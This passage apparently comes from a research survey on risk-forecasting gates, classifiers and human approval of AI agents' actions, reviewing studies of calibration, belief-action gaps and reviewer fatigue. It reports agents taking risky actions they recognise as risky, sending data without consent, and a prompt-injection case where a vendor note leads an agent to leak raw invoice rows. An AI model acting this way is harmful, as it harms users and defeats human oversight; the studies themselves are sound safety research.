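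Small changes in format can also matter. When Hu reworded the moderation policy, models kept their tendency to flag too much or too little in 11 of 12 tests, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in 4 of the 12. An operator should therefore recheck calibration after changing the model or anything in the prompt.

Recalibration can partly get around the rounding, because an operator doesn't have to take the model's answers literally. Suppose the operator has recorded the outcomes of 11,000 actions. The model gave 10,000 of them a harm probability of 0%, and 2 of those did harm. It gave the other 1,000 a probability of 5%, and 4 of those did harm. The operator can then read "0%" as 0.02% and "5%" as 0.4%, and a threshold of 0.05% falls between them. (Two harms are too few to be confident that the true rate in the first group is below 0.05%.)

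A model that answers in steps of 5% can therefore be used with a threshold of 0.05%, but only if it sorts actions into groups and each group's probability comes from the records. Recalibration can't separate actions that got the same answer from the model, so within the "0%" group, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of harm gets the same forecast as one with a one-in-500 chance.

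## Do agents act on the risks they predict?

A forecast prevents harm only if a different forecast would have led to a different decision. Suppose the agent in the branch-deletion case reads that its command has a 0.15 probability of destroying work someone needs. If the agent would also have run the command at 0.9, the number has no effect, however well calibrated. A written warning also has no effect if the agent agrees with it and deletes the branches anyway.

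Researchers can test whether an agent acts on the risks it predicts by changing the forecast or the stakes and checking whether the action changes. Often it doesn't, whether the forecast is written in prose or given as a probability.

### Advice and vetoes

Zhao and colleagues compared agents that got no forecast with agents in the advisory and binding arrangements. In the advisory setting, the agent could choose whether to consult the world model, while in the binding setting a gate checked each eligible action. By default, the same language model served as both the agent and the world model.

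The researchers ran four models in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with rules about which tools and data an agent may use, and IS-Bench has simulated household chores. In the table, the HarnessAudit figures are scores out of 100 for following the rules. The IS-Bench figures are the percentage of runs that passed the benchmark's checks for both success and safety.

| Environment and agent | No forecast | Advisory | Binding |
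|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAudit: Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| HarnessAudit: Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| HarnessAudit: GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| HarnessAudit: GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| IS-Bench: Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| IS-Bench: Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| IS-Bench: GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| IS-Bench: GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

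On digital workflows, the binding gate made all four agents safer, which is a better result than the paper's title suggests. Three of them also completed less of their work, with completion scores falling by 8.4 points for GLM, 4.7 for GPT and 1.2 for Qwen. Gemini's score hardly changed. On household tasks, the binding gate clearly helped only Gemini, and GLM did worse with it.

Advice had no consistent effect. Some of the differences are probably noise, since Qwen's safety score without forecasts was 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three baselines. But advice lowered Qwen's score in all three comparisons, by 3.4 to 5.9 points. On household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the world model it was offered, yet its rate of safe success fell by 5.5 points. Either the drop was chance, or offering the tool was enough to change the agent's behavior.

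Advice did so little partly because agents seldom asked for it. They consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of the digital workflows and in at most 16% of the household runs. In the digital workflows, agents changed their proposal after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate at which an unsafe action became a safe one never exceeded 20%. Agents also used forecasts as reassurance. One agent consulted the world model before filing a compliance report. The forecast was zero risk, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

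The binding gate also raised the average number of tokens used per task, from about 135,000 to 850,000 on digital workflows (6.3 times as many) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 on household tasks (3.2 times).

### Risks several steps away

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from how agents responded to them. They stopped recorded runs partway through and asked seven models whether the current action, or a specified later one, would break a safety rule. The later actions were up to five steps away on HarnessAudit and two on IS-Bench.

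Several models had much lower recall, the share of risky actions they caught, when they had to forecast beyond the current action, even where their overall accuracy held up. On digital workflows, Qwen3.5-27B's recall was lower at every later step than at the first, whether it forecast the later step directly or worked towards it one step at a time. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had fairly stable recall when it forecast directly, and some other models' recall recovered at later steps.

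This is a poor result for gates that try to look far ahead, but the test does not quite measure how well forecasters predict delayed harm. The label for the third step records whether the third action in that run broke a rule, so the forecaster must guess the agent's later choices as well as their consequences. In the Python example, those choices matter less because the upgrade itself breaks the package manager.

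A gate that checks every action can also wait to judge the third action until the agent proposes it. Forecasts were generally most reliable at that distance. But waiting doesn't help if the first action has already done something irreversible.

### Forecasts altered on purpose

To test whether the content of a forecast mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the binding setting in three ways. In the first, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders, and removed the risk score and suggested alternatives. In the second, they inverted the forecast, so that the gate blocked actions the world model rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. In the third, they ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and replaced the forecast with a report of what happened. The table gives the results for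 Qwen3.5-27B.

| What the gate and agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast, no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the forecast's explanation with unrelated text raised safety by 3.46 points and cut completion by 10.49. This version kept the world model's judgment of whether an action was risky, so the gate could still block the same kinds of action. The agent lost only the reason for the block and the suggestion for what to do instead. The result fits SafePred's own tests, where removing the written guidance left safety intact but reduced the number of finished tasks. This suggests that the risk judgment protects safety, while the written guidance helps agents finish tasks. Safety may have risen with unrelated text because agents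 blocked without a reason did less, and so broke fewer rules.

The inverted forecasts are an extreme case of the same effect. With its gate working backwards, Qwen got its highest safety score of the five because it finished almost nothing. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. These figures show that a safety score is meaningless without a completion score, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents understood their forecasts.

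Unrelated text had the same effect on GLM as on Qwen, but it lowered both safety and completion for Gemini, which suggests that Gemini was using the explanations. Gemini also gained the most from the accurate information that trial runs provided. Its safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and it completed slightly more work. Trial runs changed safety by less than a point for Qwen and GLM. Better forecasts would therefore have helped Gemini but made little difference to Qwen and GLM.

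No version paired a correct verdict with a plausible but false explanation, which would be the most direct test of whether an agent reads the explanations it gets.

### When the stakes change and the decision does not

Numbers have the same problem, even when a model is acting on its own confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval in which a model either answers a question and states its confidence or abstains. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. A model with confidence *c* can expect *c* − (1 − *c*)λ from answering, so it should answer only if

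*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

This is the expected-cost rule for a gate, applied to answering instead of allowing an action. The model should answer only if its confidence is at least 9% when λ is 0.1, 50% when λ is 1, and 99% when λ is 100.

The test covered ten models and three sets of questions. As the penalty λ rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence barely changed, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the share of questions on which they abstained barely changed either. They still answered almost every question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, even when the penalty was high enough that abstaining on most of them would have been better. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

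*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, reports that GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended mainly on its confidence. Each 10-percentage-point increase in confidence made the model about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and it abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. Other models behaved similarly.

Both findings could be true if models use their confidence but compare it with a fixed threshold, whatever the stakes. A threshold of 77% is right when a wrong answer does about 3.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, but far too low when it does 100 times as much. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks. If it is correct, an agent would be somewhat more careful with actions it was unsure of, but no more careful with a production database than with a scratch file.

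### Acting against a stated belief

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events, then told them to bet on the same events in line with their beliefs, at the odds on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The models bet on the side their own probabilities favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. GPT-4o and two Gemini models had bet perfectly on a coin toss, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle for the stronger models.

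A reasonable revision of the model's forecast after seeing the odds can't explain a bet in the wrong direction. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market odds imply 40%, any compromise between the two is above 40%, so the model should still bet that the event will happen.

Pal and colleagues found milder gaps between models' confidence and their actions in other settings. Models with access to a reliable search tool often failed to use it when their confidence was low. When a user objected, they also gave up some answers they were sure of and defended others they doubted. Better calibration was only weakly correlated with more consistent behaviour, at 0.17 on average, though that figure is rough because it comes from only seven models. An operator therefore can't assume that a well-calibrated model will act on its probabilities.

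The material shown with a question can change an agent's action while barely changing its stated probability. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a forecast, search for more information, or decline on the grounds that the outcome was unpredictable. They gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators, but their stated probabilities barely changed. In a related test, a panel of invented figures had as much effect as a real one.

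The error was usually mild, because most of these forecasts were within 15 points of 50%. It was also concentrated in some of the models, and four of the 12 never gave a forecast, whatever panel they saw. The error is still worrying for a gate, because models gave these forecasts even though nothing in the panel made the question answerable. Agents at work see many dashboards and logs, which could have the same effect.

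One objection to these studies is that a probability a model states in one conversation may not match its estimate when it acts in another. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) avoids this problem by collecting the probability and the action together, in a variant of chess. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, and each player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. On every turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

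Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures while stating a probability above 50% that the captured piece was the royal one, and was right only once. Four other configurations were right 14% to 50% of the time, but on at most 24 such captures each. These are failures of calibration. Joshi measured consistency separately. When Flash-Lite had listed at least two candidate squares, 73.6% of its captures hit a square that wasn't on the list, and the overlap between captures and candidates was no better than chance.

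That second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are good reasons to capture a piece that probably isn't royal, such as winning a rook. In one game, the model won by capturing a piece it had given zero probability of being royal. The royal piece's location was also nearly unpredictable, since even a program built to track it couldn't reliably beat an even spread of probabilities. A well-calibrated model would therefore have stated low probabilities throughout.

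It isn't clear why agents sometimes act against their own beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid with walls and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason in writing first. These numbers are rough because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the moves made after reasoning. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but went that way anyway.

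In half of the decisions, the model had chosen its move before it was halfway through its reasoning. If larger agents behave the same way, a forecast probably influences an action more when it comes before the agent starts to reason about that action than when it comes at the end.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

The evidence so far concerns questions, bets and games. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the same gap on harmful actions. They used ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the agent's tools, and built three tests from each of 328 risky runs.

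- Knowing: the model reads a general description, for example that a user's disk was nearly full and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. It has to say whether this was risky.
- Recognizing: the model reads the actual record of the run and answers the same question.
- Avoiding: the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action. It passes only if an evaluator gives its next actions the top safety score.

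The table shows the percentage of cases that four of the models passed. The last two columns repeat the third test with safety guidelines in the agent's prompt and with a separate verifier.

| Model | Knowing | Recognizing | Avoiding | Avoiding, with safety prompt | Avoiding, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7 | 88.4 | 18.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 81.1 | 9.1 | 53.6 | 72.3 |
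| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 15.6 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8 | 78.4 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 45.4 |

The gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models. But none of these models is newer than early 2025, and later agents may do better.

Two features of the tests make the gap look larger than it is. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score perfectly on the knowledge and recognition tests. Tang and colleagues also chose runs in which agents had already acted unsafely, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18% pass rate doesn't measure how often it acts safely in ordinary use.

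The verifier is a second call to the same model. It reads the run and the proposed action, and if it finds a risk, it writes a critique and the agent tries again. Before the verifier runs, another call summarizes the situation in general terms, because the models were better at judging general descriptions than detailed records. In one example, an agent was about to send out financial data. Given the record alone, the verifier flagged the date range, but with the summary it flagged that the user had never agreed to share the data.

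Tang and colleagues report that this cut risky actions by 55.3%, by which they mean percentage points. The average pass rate on the third test rose from 14.0% to 69.3%, so failures fell by nearly two thirds, from 86.0% to 30.7%. The safety prompt alone raised the pass rate to 45.3%. Average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.72 to about 1.2 with either remedy.

The model's knowledge of risk was the same in both roles, so most of the improvement probably came from asking it to judge an action rather than complete a task. Some may also come from the grading, because the verifier looks for risky tool calls made without the user's confirmation, which the evaluator also penalizes.

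An agent can also protect the user by quitting. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) let 12 models quit in ToolEmu's 144 scenarios. The option alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. When the prompt said that the agent must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, the score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

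One example shows why the option alone isn't enough. A user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent with only the option writes that this is ambiguous, guesses that the first address is the main one, and sends the money. The agent with the explicit instruction stops and asks.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58%, and its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The open-weight models gained only about 0.15 in safety, and most rarely quit. Every scenario was designed to be risky and underspecified, so quitting was often the right response, but an agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be useless.

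### Taking the decision away from the agent

One simple remedy is to make the agent commit to a judgment immediately before it acts. When Aggarwal's models first had to classify a question as knowable or unknowable, they chose unknowable 90% of the time and then gave a forecast in only 0.4% of those cases. Training can have a similar effect. After Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, it stopped answering the original unknowable questions. But the effect disappeared when the required output format left no room for reasoning, and in one run of a variant, the model answered all 48 unknowable questions. An operator who relied on such training could lose the protection by changing the output template.

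A threshold applied outside the agent is more reliable because the agent's inclination to finish the task does not affect the result. Wang and colleagues tested this by applying the formula above to each model's stated confidence in its RiskEval answers. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the rule improved every model's score. Scores at these penalties range from −1 to just above 0. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169.

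All ten scores were still below zero, the score for always abstaining. The rule made decisions follow stated confidence, but the confidence was wrong. Suppose that λ is 10, so the threshold is 91%, and that a model states 95% confidence on questions it gets right half the time. Under the rule, the model answers these questions and loses an average of 4.5 points on each. Similarly, a rule that approved any capture with more than 50% confidence would have approved all 62 of Flash-Lite's, and 61 of them would have missed the royal piece.

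A binding gate can let a dangerous action through if the risk score is too low, even when the agent cooperates and the forecast describes the hazard correctly. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household runs, an agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked it and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow that strip to be switched off, so it proposed pouring again. The world model's forecast described the strip as still live but gave the action a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate therefore let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

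Prose has a disadvantage as the basis for a verdict, because the model that converts it into a verdict may describe a danger accurately and still approve the action, just as an agent might. It helps to use a separate model, as Tang and colleagues did with their verifier. Claude Code's auto mode also hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier. Neither approach guarantees that the verdict follows from the forecast.

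An outside rule also cannot make the agent finish its work. When it blocks a command, the agent has to find another way, and some agents give up. An operator can allow for this by including abandoned tasks in B, the cost of a needless block. If one needless block in ten leads the agent to abandon a task worth $50, B rises from $1 to $6. If the harm still costs $2,000, the threshold for blocking rises from 0.05% to 0.3%. Written guidance that helps the agent recover would lower B and allow a stricter threshold.

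## What human reviewers do with words and numbers

When a gate sends an action to a person, that person has to understand the forecast well enough to catch both the agent's mistakes and the gate's. If the forecast is that deleting the 14 branches "may" destroy a colleague's work, the reviewer has to guess how likely that is. A probability of 0.15 gives the likelihood but doesn't show the reviewer what to check. Nobody seems to have compared the two formats on approvals of agents' actions, so much of the evidence comes from other fields, such as intelligence analysis and climate science.

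### One phrase, read as 20% and as 80%

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls that a State Department official asked what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

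Kent's remedy was to tie a few phrases to fixed ranges.

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

These phrases would work poorly in a gate. The branch deletion's 15% falls between the two lowest ranges. A threshold of 0.05% is far below the lowest range, so "almost certainly not" would describe both actions the gate should block and many it should allow.

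Kent's colleagues resisted, and one complained of "bogus precision". According to the CIA's introduction to the essay, Kent's efforts to quantify such judgments did not prevail. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other phrases. Many organizations have since written their own lists of approved phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that these lists vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few.

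### Putting the number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a list of this kind with its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to read sentences from the 2007 report and give a number for each probability phrase. Their answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

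Budescu later summarized this research for a meeting of the IPCC (2016). In every sample, the public read the phrases as much closer to 50% than the IPCC's authors intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) lists the samples as members of one university community, a nationally representative group of Americans, and people in 25 countries. If reviewers of agents' actions make the same error, they will overestimate risks that a gate labels "very unlikely" and underestimate those it labels "very likely".

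The researchers proposed printing the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". They randomly assigned people to see either this version or the phrases alone with the IPCC's table. Budescu describes the combined format as "highly beneficial". The experiment is good evidence that a gate should write "unlikely (10% to 20%)" rather than "unlikely". But it was run by the team that proposed the format, and it tested how people understand a sentence, not whether they make better decisions.

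### When a model writes the word and a person reads it

Language models add another source of misunderstanding. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 probability expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but they put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. The human average also combines different readings, since some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%.

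Most models also assigned higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people did. If a model writes that data loss is "unlikely", the reviewer will therefore tend to infer a lower probability than the model assigns to that word. Readers in the climate studies made the opposite error and overestimated low probabilities. An operator can't tell which error will be larger without testing the gate's wording on its reviewers.

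An earlier comparison, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found larger gaps for some words. GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from those of 123 survey respondents on 12 of 17 phrases. The medians were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but identical for "almost certain". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts. People agreed fairly well on strong phrases. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) reports that respondents to the same survey put "highly likely" at 90%, give or take 8 points.

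A model can also lose information when it turns its own number into a word. In another test in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, researchers gave a model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 percentage points on average. Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 it would have had by answering 50 every time. A gate that has a number should therefore pass it directly to the reviewer and never recover it from the prose.

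### What a bare number leaves out

Numbers can look more precise than the evidence allows. Kent first tried to attach separate odds to 11 phrases, but gave up because the intelligence didn't support such fine distinctions. Similarly, if a model that answers in steps of five percentage points gives the branch deletion a 15% chance of harm, "10% to 20%" reflects the precision of its forecast better than "15.0%" does.

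Very small numbers are also hard to read. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did when both scales were logarithmic. They also cite a study in which engineering students had particular trouble with negative powers of ten, such as 10⁻⁴. A reviewer would probably find "5 in 10,000" easier to read than 0.0005, though neither study tested that. The UK's National Risk Register uses counts, such as "1 to 5 in 500", but its lowest category is "less than 1 in 500", which would group a risk at the 0.05% threshold with one a thousand times smaller.

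More basically, reviewers can't check a bare number against what they know. A programmer may know that one of the 14 branches belongs to a colleague who is on leave, but can't tell from a 0.15 whether the gate has already factored that in. If the request lists the branches and their owners, the programmer can spot the problem in seconds.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Controlled studies have found mixed results on whether adding an explanation helps. In most of these studies, an AI recommends an answer and the person decides whether to follow it. An explanation is useful if it helps people reject wrong advice, and harmful if it only makes all advice more convincing.

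*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people on two tasks, predicting whether a student would pass a class and predicting whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right, but people followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase in following across the explanation groups came from people following wrong predictions.

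Marusich and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments by overlapping teams. In these experiments, people made better decisions when they saw information about the AI's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction, while explanations did not improve accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for showing reviewers numbers, but the tasks used tables of facts about people rather than an agent's commands.

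Other recent experiments measured how explanations affect people's decisions or their confidence:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice from 61.8% to 66.9%. They did so by making people follow the AI more often, not by helping them tell good advice from bad. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always following it.
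- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were somewhat more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explanations had no effect on their confidence.

Across the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers and estimated the probability that each was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

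Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is A", a negligible difference. Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases where the phrase ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. Words can therefore convey a probability if software chooses them to match it.

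Even then, people's own answers to the quiz questions did not improve, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. A reviewer who suspects that a deletion is dangerous only has to stop it or ask a colleague, so better calibrated estimates may help more with approvals than they did with the quiz.

Some explanations do help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI, reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict when people switched. The paper also cites work showing that explanations help more when they reveal where an AI might fail. For a gate, this favours a statement such as "three of these branches contain commits that exist nowhere else" over a fluent paragraph about why old branches are usually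 safe to delete.

### Four ways to ask for approval

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on approvals of agents' actions. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

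The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
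| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

On the last screen, the reviewer read that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The screen highlighted the supporting log entries but showed no verdict or probability, leaving the reviewer to compare the result with the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the effect of organizing them is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

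Reviewers caught 45% of unsafe requests with the first screen and 76% with the last. Under the assumptions in the earlier cost example, asking a person is worthwhile only if they catch slightly more than half of the harms, so whether it is worthwhile could depend on the screen's design. But half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work. Hossain and colleagues also did not test false statements of consequence, and they warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers.

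*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with that warning. It reports three studies, each with 12 people who used or reviewed a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Its answer was wrong in ten of the twelve completed attempts, even though a person was supervising. People who missed errors often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and they found fewer errors with a flowchart of that process than with either of the other two alternative displays.

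The study's final interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants, but they suggest that a clear display can increase false confidence, so an operator should measure missed errors as well as speed.

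### The study of 1,053 testers

Fatigue may matter more than the wording of a request. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

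The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The published counts also show how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
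| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to check everything that auto mode allowed would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Letting people overrule its blocks would have been much worse, because they had approved 800 of the 937 commands it stopped. Both figures assume people would decide as they did in the study, where they did not know that a classifier had flagged anything. A warning with a specific reason might have changed many of those 800 decisions.

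The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. The study also did not compare forecast formats, so it doesn't show whether a probability or a description of the harm would have helped.

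Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences between users or tasks could explain part of the gap.

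Anthropic also reports that users reject only 3% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject only 1% of requests. The testers' low catch rate is much better evidence that people stop reading.

### How many requests should reach a person

Too many prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

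Cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
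|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model, which referred some actions to the user | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that they were asked about under those rules. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The day was also too short to show the kind of fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts. Still, the study does not support the idea that people use the time saved on routine prompts to examine the risky ones.

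A better reason to send reviewers fewer requests is that a larger share of them can be dangerous. The invented forecaster from the first section rated 1,000 actions, of which 10 (1%) were harmful. Reviewing all 1,000 would take about nine hours at 33 seconds per request, the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. Reviewing only the 20 actions rated 0.30 would take 11 minutes, and six of them (30%) would be harmful. The reviewer's situation would then be closer to the study's, where half of the requests were unsafe, than to ordinary permission prompts.

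A number helps a human reviewer most here, because the operator can use it to choose which requests the reviewer sees and in what order. A risk score is enough for ranking. With calibrated probabilities, the operator can also calculate the expected number of harms among the requests that nobody reviews, which is four in this example. The gate has to block or allow those requests on its own.

Reviewing plans may also use people's attention better than reviewing commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Part of the difference must be that someone may reject a harmless plan just because they want the work done another way, but the figure does show that people read plans and respond to them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends confirming the goal and scope before a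 task starts. In the branch deletion example, asking "local branches only, or the server too?" at that stage could have prevented the problem. Later checks are still needed, because an agent can depart from a good plan halfway through, as it did in the auditor example.

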